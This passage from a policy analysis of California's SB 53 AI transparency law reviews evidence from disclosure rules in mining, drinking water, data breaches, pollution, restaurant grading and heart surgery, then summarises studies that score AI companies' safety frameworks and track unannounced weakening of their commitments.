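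SB 53 addresses this by allowing redactions. A company could report that outside testers spent 200 hours attacking its filter for pathogen requests and that the filter blocked 98% of their attempts, while withholding the phrases that got through. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can safely publish general information about risks, especially risks that researchers have already demonstrated in other models. They recommend disclosing specific weaknesses first to the people who can fix them.

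Supporters of publication also draw on a lesson from computer security, where specialists have long distrusted "security through obscurity", meaning protection that fails once attackers learn how it works. A company that hides a flaw may leave it unfixed while attackers find it by trial and error. Publishing the flaw after a repair gives the company a deadline and lets others fix the same flaw. The comparison is weaker for AI models whose weights have been released for download. A software maker can send out a patch, but an AI company cannot recall downloaded copies of its model, so a weakness it describes may stay usable for as long as people keep them.

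Redaction weakens the other mechanisms. The details that would help an attacker, such as how testers got round a filter, are often the ones an independent expert would need to judge whether the filter is adequate. The company decides what to remove, and outsiders who haven't seen the original cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or merely convenient for the company. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that some information should go to a government agency or a certified auditor rather than the public. Illinois will give auditors the unredacted documents. In California, publication will deter carelessness mainly in matters that a company can discuss openly, such as who approves a release and which tests it must pass.

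### An illustrative sum

A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how these uncertainties combine.

In a hypothetical case, 60% of the total catastrophic risk from AI comes from models that the law covers. For half of that risk, the companies' frameworks name a safeguard that would be adequate if they used it. In 20% of those cases, the publication duty causes a company to adopt the safeguard when it otherwise would not have. These cases account for 6% of the total risk (60% × 50% × 20%). The safeguard halves the risk there, so the total risk falls by 3%. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 1% a year, it would now be 0.97%.

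| Factor | Invented value | Fall in total risk if this factor alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that comes from covered models | 60% | 5% |
| Share of that risk for which frameworks name an adequate safeguard | 50% | 6% |
| Share of those cases in which the duty causes adoption | 20% | 15% |
| Reduction in risk from the safeguard | 50% | 6% |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the result. The third factor matters most because it is the smallest and has the most room to rise. It is also the hardest to estimate, because outsiders cannot observe what a company would have done without the law. If the duty caused adoption in only 2% of cases, the total risk would fall by 0.3%.

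Vague wording lowers the second factor, since a framework that names no definite safeguard cannot lead a company to adopt one. Small fines and weak verification lower the third. The first could fall if companies tried to escape the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that critics worry some companies will keep their models just below the law's computing threshold or arrange their business to stay under its revenue threshold.

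The calculation also assumes that the duty never does harm. Suppose that in 5% of the same cases it led a company to drop an adequate safeguard, perhaps because its lawyers no longer wanted to promise it. Since the safeguard had halved the risk, losing it would double the risk in those cases and add 1.5 units. This would cancel half of the gain, even though companies adopted safeguards four times as often as they dropped them.

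However, the calculation counts only what companies do in response to the publication duty itself. Legislators might also use evidence from the published frameworks to require particular safeguards by law. If they did, and companies complied, adoption could approach 100% and the reduction in total risk could approach 15%. Much of that reduction would be due to the later law, and only the part that depended on evidence from the published frameworks could be attributed to publication.

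## Natural experiments: what disclosure laws did in other industries

Governments required safety disclosures from mines, waterworks and hospitals long before they required them from AI developers, and researchers have studied the effects. Most of these studies are natural experiments, in which a law covers only some companies, or takes effect earlier in some states, and researchers compare how much each group changed. Suppose injuries fall from 100 a year to 80 at mines under a new rule, and from 100 to 90 at other mines. The researchers credit the rule with the extra fall of 10. This is correct only if the two groups would have changed equally without the rule, and many disputes in this field are about whether they would have.

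The measured effects range from reductions of a third or more to no change, and one disclosure scheme left patients worse off. Nearly all of these laws made organisations publish outcomes, such as injuries or violations. Laws that made them write plans are closer to SB 53, but there is less evidence on them.

### Mines: republishing what was already public

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Later that year Senator Jay Rockefeller added a mine-safety section to the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. It requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include serious safety citations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths in those reports. US companies must also announce within four business days any official order that declares an imminent danger at one of their mines.

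The federal mine inspectorate had already been posting the same facts on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But the site had few visitors, and anyone who wanted a company's whole record had to piece it together mine by mine.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of SEC-registered owners with all other US mines from 2002 to 2013. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the registered owners' mines relative to the others. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or led to at least a week's absence, fell by 13%. Coal output per hour worked also fell, by 7.1%, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. Better paperwork alone would not have reduced output, so the drop suggests that the owners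 took real precautions.

The main weakness is that a disaster prompted the law, so public anger may have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones even without the new reports. Christensen and colleagues tested this by examining 2006, when accidents in West Virginia killed 14 miners and Congress tightened the rules for every mine. Both groups of mines reacted alike. They also considered whether inspectors had become more lenient with companies that had more to lose. If inspectors had been downgrading serious violations to minor ones, minor citations should have held steady or risen, but they fell too.

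The pressure may have come from investors. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. The reaction was stronger when an order appeared in a company filing as well as on the inspectorate's website.

The leading AI companies had likewise published their frameworks before SB 53 required them to. The mine study suggests that a law requiring disclosure of information that is already public can still have an effect if it brings the information to the attention of people who had overlooked it and whose decisions matter to the company. SB 53 changes less, because it requires a company to post its framework on its own website, where readers could already find the voluntary ones.

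### Drinking water: telling the public what the regulator knew

US water utilities had reported violations of drinking-water standards to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for many years before Congress passed a law in 1996 requiring them to tell their customers too. The first reports to customers covered violations from 1998. The water studies are therefore the best available evidence on what public access adds when a regulator already has the information, although the utilities' reports list violations rather than plans, which is what AI safety frameworks contain.

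The duty depended on a utility's size. Utilities with up to 500 customers only had to provide a report on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to put it online. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead's *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008) compared utilities on either side of each cut-off, using data on 517 Massachusetts systems between 1990 and 2003. It found that utilities required to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project's summary.

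*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) is a later, national study of 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. It counted health-related violations, such as a contaminant above its legal limit. Disclosure reduced these violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years the researchers could observe. The requirement to disclose mattered more than the method. Mailing the disclosures and posting them online may have reduced violations further, but those results were less robust.

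Why the reports worked is unclear. Customers could hardly switch suppliers, since nearly all the utilities were local monopolies and half were publicly owned. If political pressure had been the cause, the effect would probably have varied with customers' income, education or party loyalties, but Baker and colleagues found no such differences. They think the most likely explanation is that measuring and reporting led utilities to learn and to improve their processes, though they had no data on what happened inside each utility.

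If they are right, public reporting worked less because people read the reports than because it made managers pay attention. This supports the idea that preparing a safety framework can improve a company's own decisions. However, a water manager who compiles a report sees specific failures against a national standard, whereas an AI company that writes a framework sets its own standard and may not learn of any failure.

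Unreported violations are the main weakness of the water studies. US government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the EPA. If under-reporting differed between large and small utilities, it would distort the comparison. Utilities could also choose when and where to take samples to avoid detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some did. A utility could also have reduced its bacterial violations by adding more disinfectant, which kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. However, the researchers found no sign that by-product violations rose as bacterial ones fell.

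### Data breaches: who acts on the warning

Between 2003 and 2018 every US state passed a law requiring organisations to notify people when someone steals or exposes their personal data. Legislators hoped that people would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that embarrassment would push companies to improve their security.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used data from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after they adopted a disclosure law with states that had not yet adopted one. It found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. The result depends on the period, because data up to 2006 had shown no significant effect, as Romanosky explained in a post that the blogger Dissent reproduced in *Recommended* (2010).

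The figures came from victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and many victims never complain. Romanosky and colleagues did not try to count breaches, because a breach law makes companies reveal breaches they would previously have kept quiet, so the recorded number rises even if security improves. The same problem will affect anyone who counts critical safety incidents under SB 53.

Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, extended the data to 2020 and analyzed the laws' provisions separately. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic" comparison from a weighted average of states without it, with weights chosen to match the state's earlier record of identity theft. The estimated effect is the difference in identity theft between the state and its synthetic comparison after adoption.

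| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify affected people | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notices | −9.3% |
| Notice when thieves take encrypted data with the key | −11.5% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

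Requiring notice to regulators and credit agencies was associated with larger falls than the basic duty to tell the public. Kesari infers that it helps to inform bodies with more expertise and resources than ordinary consumers have. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. More notices might lead more victims to file reports even if thefts don't rise, but Kesari found little evidence for that. People who receive many letters about trivial breaches may also stop reading them. Romanosky and colleagues report that earlier critics of the laws raised this concern.

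In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), however, Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler found no fall in the number or size of breaches and no later fall in the misuse of stolen data. They call these results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data were good enough to rule out a sizeable effect. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still called the question "far from settled".

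Much of this evidence would make sense if the laws did little for corporate security but helped some people protect themselves after a breach. That benefit would not carry over to AI, because someone who reads that a model's filter for pathogen requests is weak has no equivalent of a credit freeze. Kesari's result for regulators is more encouraging, but it supports SB 53's confidential incident reports more than its published frameworks.

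### When polluters report on themselves

Under the Toxics Release Inventory, perhaps the best-known disclosure programme in the United States, factories that release more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report the quantities to the EPA, which publishes them. Romanosky and colleagues summarise two early studies of its effects. James Hamilton found in 1995 that the first publication cut reporting companies' share prices by 0.3%, or $4.1 million in stock value, on the day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose share prices fell the most went on to reduce their emissions the most.

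The evidence that publication led investors to react and factories to pollute less relies on emissions figures that the companies reported themselves. The companies that lost the most on the stock market also had the strongest reason to report lower numbers the next time. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. Some of the apparent reductions may therefore not have happened. The inventory also lacks a natural comparison group, since factories below the reporting threshold file no figures.

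Mistakes in the data can also overstate emissions. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate an alarming hot spot of cancer-causing emissions in the EPA's data for Portland and found that it was not real. The agency had published the false figures on its website, yet they had led to no public outcry or enforcement action.

Companies also self-report the information in their transparency reports under SB 53. The ban on misleading statements gives them a reason to be accurate, but no public agency measures a model's risk the way the EPA's monitors measure air pollution. Outsiders can partly fill this gap by testing a released model's safeguards, but they cannot test a model that a company uses only internally or check whether a company followed its procedure before a launch.

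### Restaurant grades: a success that later data undid

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants display at the door. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, diners began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Few disclosure studies had found such a large health benefit, and theirs became the standard example of successful disclosure.

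Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis and at first got the same result. They then extended the hospital records, which had covered only 1995 to 1999, back to 1983 and forward to 2009. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness was bound to fall faster in Los Angeles than in the north as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, they found nearly the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

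Ho and colleagues also questioned the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, assuming that these and food-borne illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners' choices.

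In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Those counties had shared the outbreak, so they are the fairer comparison, and the 20% figure no longer deserves much weight. Grading may still have had an effect. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that sounder methods could miss even a substantial benefit.

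By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading since 2003. In 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified, officials or commentators cited the finding that illness fell. California's law likewise became a template for other states before anyone could measure its results.

Inspectors also weakened the grades. *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, finds serious flaws in how grading works in practice. The Transparency Policy Project's account of restaurant grading mentions grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

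Diners do seem to respond to hygiene scores they see while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions for those restaurants by a further 9% and made them less likely to receive a second alert. A company choosing an AI model sees prices, speed and benchmark scores side by side, but has to look for the safety framework separately and read it in full.

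### Heart surgery: how disclosure can do harm

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how patients fared after coronary bypass surgery. A surgeon can improve such a record by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on elderly patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, to distinguish better surgery from patient selection. The study followed everyone at risk of heart surgery, because a hospital that turned away the sickest would have appeared to improve if only patients who had an operation were counted.

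The report cards did some good by shifting a larger share of the sicker patients to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them, according to the NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But providers also selected which patients to treat. Overall, care used more resources and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients, so Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, "at least in the short run". They left open whether better statistical adjustment for severity of illness, or more experience with the system, would later change that conclusion.

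A law that made AI companies publish the share of attacks their filters block could encourage them to choose easy tests, much as medical report cards can encourage providers to turn away very ill patients. A company could raise its figure by hiring weaker attackers, giving them less time or leaving out methods it knew to be effective. Customers would then favour the company with the easiest test. SB 53 avoids this problem because it requires no such figure, but it also gives readers no number with which to compare companies. A legislature that wanted comparable figures would have to standardise the tests, just as a fair medical report card has to account for how ill the patients were.

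### Laws that require a plan

SB 53 makes AI companies write a plan and follow it but leaves the content largely to them. Scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Bennear (2007) explains in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* that traditional rules prescribe either a technique or a result, while this kind prescribes neither.

Bennear studied state laws that made factories examine how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. Factories under these laws cut their toxic releases by more than factories in other states. This is the most direct evidence from another industry that compulsory planning can change behaviour even when the law lets companies set their own goals. But the study measured releases using the Toxics Release Inventory, so the doubts about self-reported figures apply here too. The states that passed these laws may also have differed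 from the others in ways that would have led factories to cut releases anyway.

The factories also had a financial reason to follow their plans, which AI companies may lack. A plant that wastes less solvent buys less of it, so an engineer who has to write a plan may find savings the company had missed. A filter that blocks pathogen requests saves an AI company no money and may annoy legitimate biologists, so planning gives the company no commercial reason to adopt one.

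Chemical accidents are a closer match for the harms that SB 53 covers, because they are rare and can kill many people who have no dealings with the company. Under section 112(r) of the US Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file risk management plans with the EPA. Each plan describes how the plant prevents accidents and how it would respond to one, and estimates how far a worst-case release could spread. In the late 1990s the EPA intended to put the plans on the internet. Security officials and the chemical industry objected that the worst-case estimates would help terrorists choose targets, while supporters argued that neighbours had a right to know what could reach their homes.

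Congress settled the dispute in 1999 by restricting access to the worst-case estimates. The public could read them in federal reading rooms and take notes, but could not make copies. The compromise protected sensitive details without hiding them, but anyone who wanted to rank hundreds of plants by the danger to their neighbours would have had to do it by hand. Redactions under SB 53 involve the same trade-off between security and outside scrutiny.

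The chemical industry also ran its own planning programme, Responsible Care, which required managers to assess the risk of accidents, write emergency plans, train staff and communicate with the surrounding community. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that it required no particular technology or level of performance. This makes it much like the voluntary AI frameworks of 2023 to 2025, under which each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could fine it for missing them.

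*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. The study examined 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products, Michael Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because members can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

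Companies chose whether to join, so the programme may not have caused the slower progress. A company that expected trouble over its pollution record had more reason to join, to improve its reputation. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a shared code and a promise to plan will make companies safer. The programme had no sanctions, so its poor result gives some support to SB 53's fines, but it doesn't show that sanctions would have made the programme work. A maximum fine of $1 million, with no inspections, may be too weak to change what companies do.

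### When disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure succeeds when people use the information in decisions they already make, and the discloser notices and responds. They call well-designed schemes "targeted transparency". Ho and colleagues point out that the book's model case was restaurant grading, because a grade is simple and reaches diners as they decide where to eat, and that its evidence for this case came only from Los Angeles. The later reanalysis weakens the book's example more than its argument, since investors used the mine records much as the book describes.

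The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are far more sceptical. They have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", largely because people do not read, understand or act on most of what companies must tell them. They once treated the Los Angeles grades as a rare example of effective simplification, but later doubted the 20% fall in illness. Their criticism is consistent with the weaker results on breach letters. It applies less well to mines and waterworks, where disclosure seems to have worked without many consumers paying attention. Few ordinary people read safety frameworks, so their effect will depend on investors, regulators, corporate customers and the companies' own managers.

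The more successful schemes differ from most safety frameworks in four ways. They disclose a measurable outcome, readers can compare the figures, at least some readers can act on them, and the events happen often enough to show whether anything has improved.

| Scheme | What readers learn | Who finds the problems | Who can act | How often the events occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Citations and deaths | Government inspectors | Investors, managers | About 0.1 citations per hour of inspection |
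| Drinking-water reports | Violations of legal limits | Utilities and state agencies | Managers, voters | Health violations in 6.9% of yearly utility records |
| Breach notices | That someone has exposed their data | The company | Affected people, regulators | From 192 identity-theft reports in North Dakota to over 42,000 in California in 2009 |
| AI safety frameworks | How a company intends to manage risk | Mostly the company | The state, large customers, staff | Catastrophes are very rare |

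A framework describes procedures, and the accompanying transparency report must summarise the results of risk assessments. Those results measure catastrophic risk only indirectly, because a filter that blocks 98% of test attacks may still miss one that would cause a catastrophe. Mine citations are also an indirect measure, since the purpose of the law was to prevent injuries, but Christensen and colleagues could check that injuries fell along with citations. Nobody can yet check whether better test results go with fewer catastrophes.

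Violations by different water utilities are roughly comparable because every utility must meet the same legal limit for a given contaminant. AI companies choose their own thresholds and tests, so their results lack a common scale. A regulator could fix this by requiring the same outside team to run a common test on every model, but SB 53 does not require this.

Published AI safety frameworks have users who can act on them, since the Attorney General, large customers and staff can all put pressure on a company. But these users need information that would justify acting, and a general account of good intentions rarely provides it. Investors in mining companies responded when a named mine received an imminent-danger order. A comparable disclosure from an AI company would be a prompt announcement that a model had failed a required test. SB 53 makes companies report incidents to the state in confidence,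 so the state can act but investors and customers remain uninformed.

Researchers need many events to detect an effect, and managers need them to learn. A manager at a water utility who changes a treatment process can see within a year whether violations have fallen. A manager at an AI company whose plan against biological attacks has a serious gap may see nothing wrong for a decade and conclude that the plan works. Smaller failures could provide earlier feedback, such as a skipped test, an employee with unauthorised access to model weights, or a way around a filter that is discovered before criminals use it. Companies see many of these events, but SB 53 requires them to report only a narrow class of serious incidents.

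From 2028, the Illinois audits should produce something closer to a mine citation, since outside auditors will report each year where a company materially departed from its framework. Readers will be able to track the number of departures over time. But an AI company can lower that number by promising less in its framework, whereas mine citations are based on a federal safety code that mining companies can't rewrite. A falling count would be good news only if theframework had stayed at least as strict.

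## Document studies: what the published frameworks promise and how they change

SB 53 allows a company to loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Researchers can use the published documents to assess how much companies commit to and how those commitments change between versions. Two studies do this for twelve companies. One scored frameworks that companies had written voluntarily, and the other traced individual commitments through revisions up to June 2026.

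### How the voluntary frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks that twelve companies had published under the Seoul commitments. Lily Stelling and five colleagues wrote it at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. The companies range from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to smaller developers such as Cohere and South Korea's Naver. Other companies that had promised frameworks, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published any.

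The researchers adapted 65 criteria from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, which safeguards it uses, and who governs the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partial information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Within each dimension, some criteria count more than others.

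One criterion is whether a senior executive is responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions to train or release models, though its framework was unclear about whether this officer makes the decisions or checks those of others. Microsoft scored 25% for a Chief Responsible AI Officer whose duties it did not clearly define. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0%.

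Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
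|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks and airlines but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to measure some of these risks. A legislature could close much of the governance gap by requiring practices that already exist, but this wouldn't work for risk analysis where the methods don't exist yet.

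The 54% may overstate what the leading developers would accept. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was not among the five that Stelling and colleagues considered most advanced. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise strict measures because it is unlikely to have to carry them out soon.

### Wording that leaves the decision open

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They found the weaker wording where a company would have to do something costly, such as pausing development. OpenAI's framework stated that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." Anthropic left the "ultimate determination" to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

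Companies also loosened their wording between versions. In February 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". In its second framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. In the third, it wrote that it "may" update them "if deemed necessary". Outsiders can no longer show that DeepMind broke its commitment by failing to make an update, because the vaguer wording lets the company decide whether one is necessary.

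Several companies judge a model's danger against what competitors have already released. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without them, since its own model would then add little risk. If every company follows such a rule, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

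The frameworks almost entirely omit some subjects. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve scored 0% on promising that outside evaluators could write up their findings without interference, so a company could hire an independent tester and still control what the public learned from the test.

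### What the low scores mean

Low scores may reflect how young the field is. Airlines and nuclear plants developed their methods over decades, often after accidents, and Stelling and colleagues call their own standard aspirational. This is a good defence of the scores on risk analysis but a weaker one of the scores on governance, since a company doesn't need new science to name the person who can stop a release.

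The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set it so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. They also had to decide what counts as "partially" or "moderately" addressing a criterion, although they published their reasons for each of the 780 scores. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

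Rankings depend heavily on what a scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also counted safety research and other evidence beyond the framework itself, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Meta's document described threats and monitoring in more detail than DeepMind's, but that doesn't make Meta the safer company.

The scores are most useful as a baseline for judging SB 53. Stelling and colleagues left out Anthropic's separate document for the law because they considered its voluntary policy more comprehensive, and their scores do not reflect that policy's 2026 revision. The scores therefore show roughly what companies were willing to put in writing when no state could fine them for breaking their commitments. Applying the same 65 criteria to the 2026 documents would show whether that has changed.

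### Measuring unannounced changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies' own accounts of a revision would have alerted a reader who knew the framework well to a change in it. Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and nine related documents, along with every changelog or announcement that explained a revision. Seven of the companies had published at least two numbered or dated versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at these seven.

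In this study, a commitment is any statement that binds a company to a practice, however loosely. Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. New commitments had their own category. A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not.

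Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn. If that person would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment or its general subject but not what had happened to it, the change was partially announced. If the account didn't touch on it at all, the change was silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

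- strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes to its framework. Its changelog clearly describes four, such as a move from quarterly to yearly testing. It covers three security changes only with the line "we updated our security requirements", and it omits the other three. The strict rate is 60%, because it counts both the vaguely described and the omitted changes, while the lenient rate is 30%, because it counts only the omitted ones.

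The real figures were close to these. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% (252 changes) and the lenient rate was 30% (118 changes). Zhu found no account for the other four revisions, all by xAI.

Longer explanations did not clearly cover a larger share of the changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has maintained since 2023, yet 67% of the changes were not fully announced. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 of its framework in 358 words, split into six items, and 48% of the changes were not fully announced. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight cases are too few to establish a pattern.

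Anthropic has published redlines, which mark every edit in the text, for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. SB 53 requires only a justification for the revision, so a company does not have to specify what it changed.

### Which way the commitments moved

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. The table omits one of the twelve revisions, a ten-day revision of an xAI draft that made a single change.

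| Revised framework | Date of new version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced (strict rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
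| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Meta 2 | 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Naver 2.0 | 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

The 75% leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. With these included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Zhu's rules also make weakening look more common, because they count a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%. The count also gives every change the same weight, whether a company drops a promise to stop training a dangerous model or reviews a document less often.

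Some of the weakened commitments were important. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In the second version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards than it could put in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of its revisions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

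Companies announced other important retreats openly. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 of its framework no longer committed it to pausing regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if the company has a significant lead over its rivals. Similarly, in the race models described earlier, full precautions are feasible only for a developer that is well ahead.

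Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were not fully announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the difference nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the subject of the change about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make clear that a change was a weakening. For example, in September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability thresholds. One threshold had concerned AI that speeds up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new definition replaced that baseline with unspecified "historical rates" and gave no number for the speedup.

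This doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. A changelog's author may remember the new procedures that colleagues spent months designing and forget a sentence that was deleted. Zhu points out that forgetting would explain why changelogs have gaps, but not why the gaps favour the company. Zhu makes no claim about motives.

### How reliable the figures are

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the commitments independently. A Claude model did much of the first coding under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, and its two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silent revision rates. Human coders, or models from other companies, would provide a better test of the coding.

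The model coders agreed well on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes, but less well on whether companies had announced them. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a sample of fifty commitments, two newer Claude models reached about 0.92 with Zhu's codes on the direction of change. On announcements they reached only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

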